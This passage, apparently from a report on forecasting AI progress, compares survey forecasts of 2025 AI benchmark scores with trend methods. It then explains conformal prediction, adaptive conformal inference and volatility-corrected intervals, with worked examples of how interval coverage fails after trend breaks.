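| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |

On the four percentage benchmarks, the median forecasts were off by 10 points on average, while a no-change forecast was off by 40. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored much higher than earlier models on SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath. A no-change forecast that used those scores would still have been off by 30 points.

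People's median forecasts and the trend method made similar errors on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, but people did much better on RE-Bench. The trend method therefore has no clear advantage in accuracy, although anyone can repeat it and test it at other dates.

Across the five benchmarks, 81% of the 684 intervals contained the result, almost exactly the stated 80%. But those intervals concern only five outcomes, all from the same year. If AI progress had been much slower in 2025, most of them could have missed at once. Epoch AI also raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing, so the coverage for that benchmark may have been calculated from the lower figure. On a question about AI companies' revenue, where growth surprised most respondents, only 58% of the intervals contained the result.

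The announcement of o3 also shows why the date of a forecast matters. In the same survey, the median forecast for FrontierMath was about 30 points too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10 points too high among those who answered after it.

Bias is hard to correct because its direction changes. Prieto found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks up to 2023. In 2025 Cotra overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark in the survey. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports that the AI 2027 scenario predicted 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, when the best score was 74.5%. Raising every forecast to correct the earlier bias would have made the survey's medians more accurate on Cybench and OSWorld, but less accurate on SWE-bench Verified.

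### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a method's past errors into intervals for its next forecasts. It works with any forecasting method and does not assume that the errors are normally distributed. The forecaster takes n past forecasts of outcomes that were not used to fit the model and sorts their absolute errors from smallest to largest. For a 90% interval, the half-width is the error in position 0.9(n + 1), rounded up.

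Suppose the past errors on the ECI are 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 7 points. With nine errors, the position is 0.9 × 10, or 9, so the half-width is the ninth-smallest error, 7 points. If the next central forecast is 188, the interval runs from 181 to 195.

The method assumes that the nine past errors and the next one are exchangeable. Under this assumption, the next error is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest. It has a 10% chance of being the largest of the ten, which would put it outside the interval, and a 90% chance of falling inside.

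This argument also implies a minimum number of past errors. With eight, using the largest error gives only 8/9, or 88.9%, coverage, so a finite 90% interval requires at least nine errors and a 95% interval at least 19. The AI record allows only about three yearly forecasts, and three support at most 75% coverage.

Using the errors of 40 benchmarks from one year doesn't get around this, because those errors all contain the same common shock, and next year's errors will contain a different one. Suppose that common and local shocks have the same standard deviation, and that last year's common shock was zero. Last year's errors then reflect only local variation, and 90% intervals based on them would contain about 76% of next year's outcomes on average. Outcomes would also tend to fall outside their intervals together.

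A trend break also violates exchangeability. If progress speeds up, the forecast errors after the break will be larger than those before it and mostly in the same direction.

### Adaptive conformal inference

Adaptive conformal inference changes the width of the intervals in response to their recent performance. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, use the update

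α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

Here α is the intended share of misses, such as 0.1 for 90% intervals, and α_t is the share used to set the interval at step t. The value of err_t is 1 if the interval missed the outcome and 0 if it contained it. The step size γ controls how much α_t changes after each outcome.

Suppose γ is 0.05 and α_1 is 0.1. A miss lowers α to 0.1 + 0.05 × (0.1 − 1) = 0.055, so the next interval's target coverage is 94.5%. A hit raises α by only 0.005. After two misses in a row, the target coverage is 99%. After three, α is −0.035 and the next interval is infinite. Each infinite interval counts as a hit, but it takes seven of them to bring α back to zero.

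Small samples make this worse. The rank rule requires at least 18 past errors for an interval with 94.5% coverage, so a forecaster with only nine would have to give an infinite interval after the first miss.

The method's guarantee follows from adding up the updates. After T steps,

(average of err_t) − α = (α_1 − α_{T+1})/(Tγ)

Once α_t falls below zero, the interval is infinite and cannot miss, so α_t rises again. Similar reasoning applies above 1. The value therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ, and the observed share of misses differs from α by at most

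(max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ)/(Tγ)

This holds for any sequence of outcomes, including one with trend breaks. But with T = 20, γ = 0.05 and α_1 = 0.1, the bound is (0.9 + 0.05)/1 = 0.95. The share of misses can never differ from 0.1 by more than 0.9, so after 20 steps the bound doesn't rule out any result, even 20 misses in a row. The method still can't produce such a run, because its intervals become infinite after three misses.

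The bound falls to five percentage points after 380 steps, which is 95 years of quarterly forecasts. It takes 3,620 steps with the smaller γ of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès use in their experiments. They tested the method on daily stock volatility, where that many steps is realistic. A method with fixed settings failed badly on some of their 12 stocks, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive method kept coverage near 90% over two-year windows.

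Long horizons cause a further delay. If a forecaster makes a one-year forecast every month, they can't measure the first error until they have made 12 forecasts. A break can therefore spoil a whole year of forecasts before the method begins to react.

### Many series and joint coverage

Other methods deal with errors that depend on each other over time. EnbPI keeps updating its collection of past errors, so old conditions matter less. SPCI uses the most recent errors to predict the likely size of the next one. These methods help when large errors tend to follow large errors, but they do not by themselves account for errors that 40 benchmarks share.

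To predict several benchmarks at once, a forecaster needs joint coverage, the probability that all the intervals contain their outcomes. If ten benchmarks have independent errors and 90% intervals, all ten intervals will contain their outcomes only 35% of the time. Raising each interval's coverage to 99% guarantees joint coverage of at least 90%, even if the errors are correlated. But conformal prediction then requires at least 99 past errors for each benchmark.

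Another approach needs less data. For each past period, the forecaster divides every benchmark's error by its expected size and keeps the largest of the ten results. The forecaster then applies the 90% rule to these maximum errors. For example, if the chosen maximum is 2.5, every benchmark's interval extends 2.5 times its expected error in each direction. The benchmarks can depend on each other in any way within a period, but the periods must be exchangeable. This approach needs nine past periods, and adding benchmarks does not provide more periods.

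### Correcting the intervals of pretrained models

Pretrained time-series models produce prediction intervals for a series without using past forecast errors from it. In October, Cho and Matteson (2026), in *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals*, tested such intervals from Chronos, Moirai and TimesFM on records of bike rentals, river flow, electricity demand and air pollution. On the bike data, the 80% intervals averaged close to 80% coverage, but coverage fell below 60% in some periods because errors grew in the busy summer months.

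Their correction divides each past error by the standard deviation that the pretrained model had stated. It then predicts how large the next of these scaled errors, e, will be, using a GARCH model from finance:

s_t² = ω + a e_{t−1}² + b s_{t−1}²

The next interval is s_t times as wide as the stated spread implies, with a further adjustment for the shape of the error distribution. Suppose ω is 0.1, a is 0.2, b is 0.7 and the previous s was 1. After an error of three stated standard deviations, s² becomes 0.1 + 1.8 + 0.7, or 2.6, and the next interval is about 60% wider. This correction grows with the size of the miss, whereas adaptive conformal inference adjusts by the same amount for a narrow miss and a huge one.

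The table shows results for TimesFM on electricity demand, one to four steps ahead. The last column shows how far coverage typically was from 80% in windows of 100 forecasts. Quantile tracking, a method related to adaptive conformal inference, directly adjusts the interval's width after each hit or miss.

| Intervals | Average coverage | Typical local deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 72% | 10 points |
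| Adaptive conformal inference | 79% | 16 points |
| Quantile tracking | 79% | 13 points |
| EnbPI | 77% | 17 points |
| SPCI | 77% | 14 points |
| Volatility correction | 79% | 5 points |

Adaptive conformal inference improved average coverage but made local coverage less stable. The volatility correction improved both, and it had the smallest local deviation in nearly every comparison in the study. Cho and Matteson describe SPCI as the best of the conformal methods on local deviation, but quantile tracking did better in most of their results.

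AI forecasters cannot easily copy this success. Each pretrained model received 256 past observations for every forecast, and the correction needs a long run of errors to estimate its several parameters. The correction also becomes less effective beyond about four to eight steps, because the predicted size of the errors soon returns to its long-run average. It changes only the width of the interval, so it would not fix the centre of the forecast, which would also be wrong after a break in the AI trend.

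### Average coverage and coverage after a break

Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% interval every month for ten years, and 12 of the 120 intervals miss. Average coverage is exactly 90%, but if all 12 misses came in the year after a trend break, coverage was zero in the year when the forecasts mattered most. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that when the data can change in any way, adaptive conformal methods guarantee coverage only on average over the whole sequence.

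Tests can also measure how a method handles a past break rather than a future one. One of Ebrahim and colleagues' tests used an artificial process with a structural break. The classical methods' 80% intervals contained 97% to nearly 100% of the outcomes, because the break had increased their estimates of the noise. TimesFM-3's intervals were about half as wide and contained 83% to 89%. The break was already in the data, which is much easier to handle than a break after the forecast date.

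| Method | What it can promise | Just after a new break |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal prediction | Average coverage, if past and future errors are exchangeable | No guarantee |
| Adaptive conformal inference | Average coverage over a very long run, whatever happens | No guarantee, and it widens only after misses |
| Volatility correction | Coverage, if its model of the errors is correct | No guarantee, but it widens quickly after a large error |
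| Simulated future breaks | Coverage, if the assumed rate and size of breaks are correct | Some protection in advance |

Cho and Matteson prove that after a very large jump in volatility, and a first error of about the same size, their method's next interval is closer to the correct width than quantile tracking's. It can still be much too narrow. When a is 0.2, it is about 45% of the correct width, and if the errors are normally distributed, an 80% interval that narrow contains the outcome only 43% of the time. The interval for the first outcome after the jump gets no correction.

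Only a model that allows for breaks before they happen can widen that first interval. In the earlier ECI example, simulating future breaks widened the 80% interval for the next three years' gain from 39–45 points to 28–70. If the pace doubled after 18 months, the gain would be 63 points, which only the wider interval contains. But a backtest can hardly check the assumed rate of breaks when the record has only one clear break.
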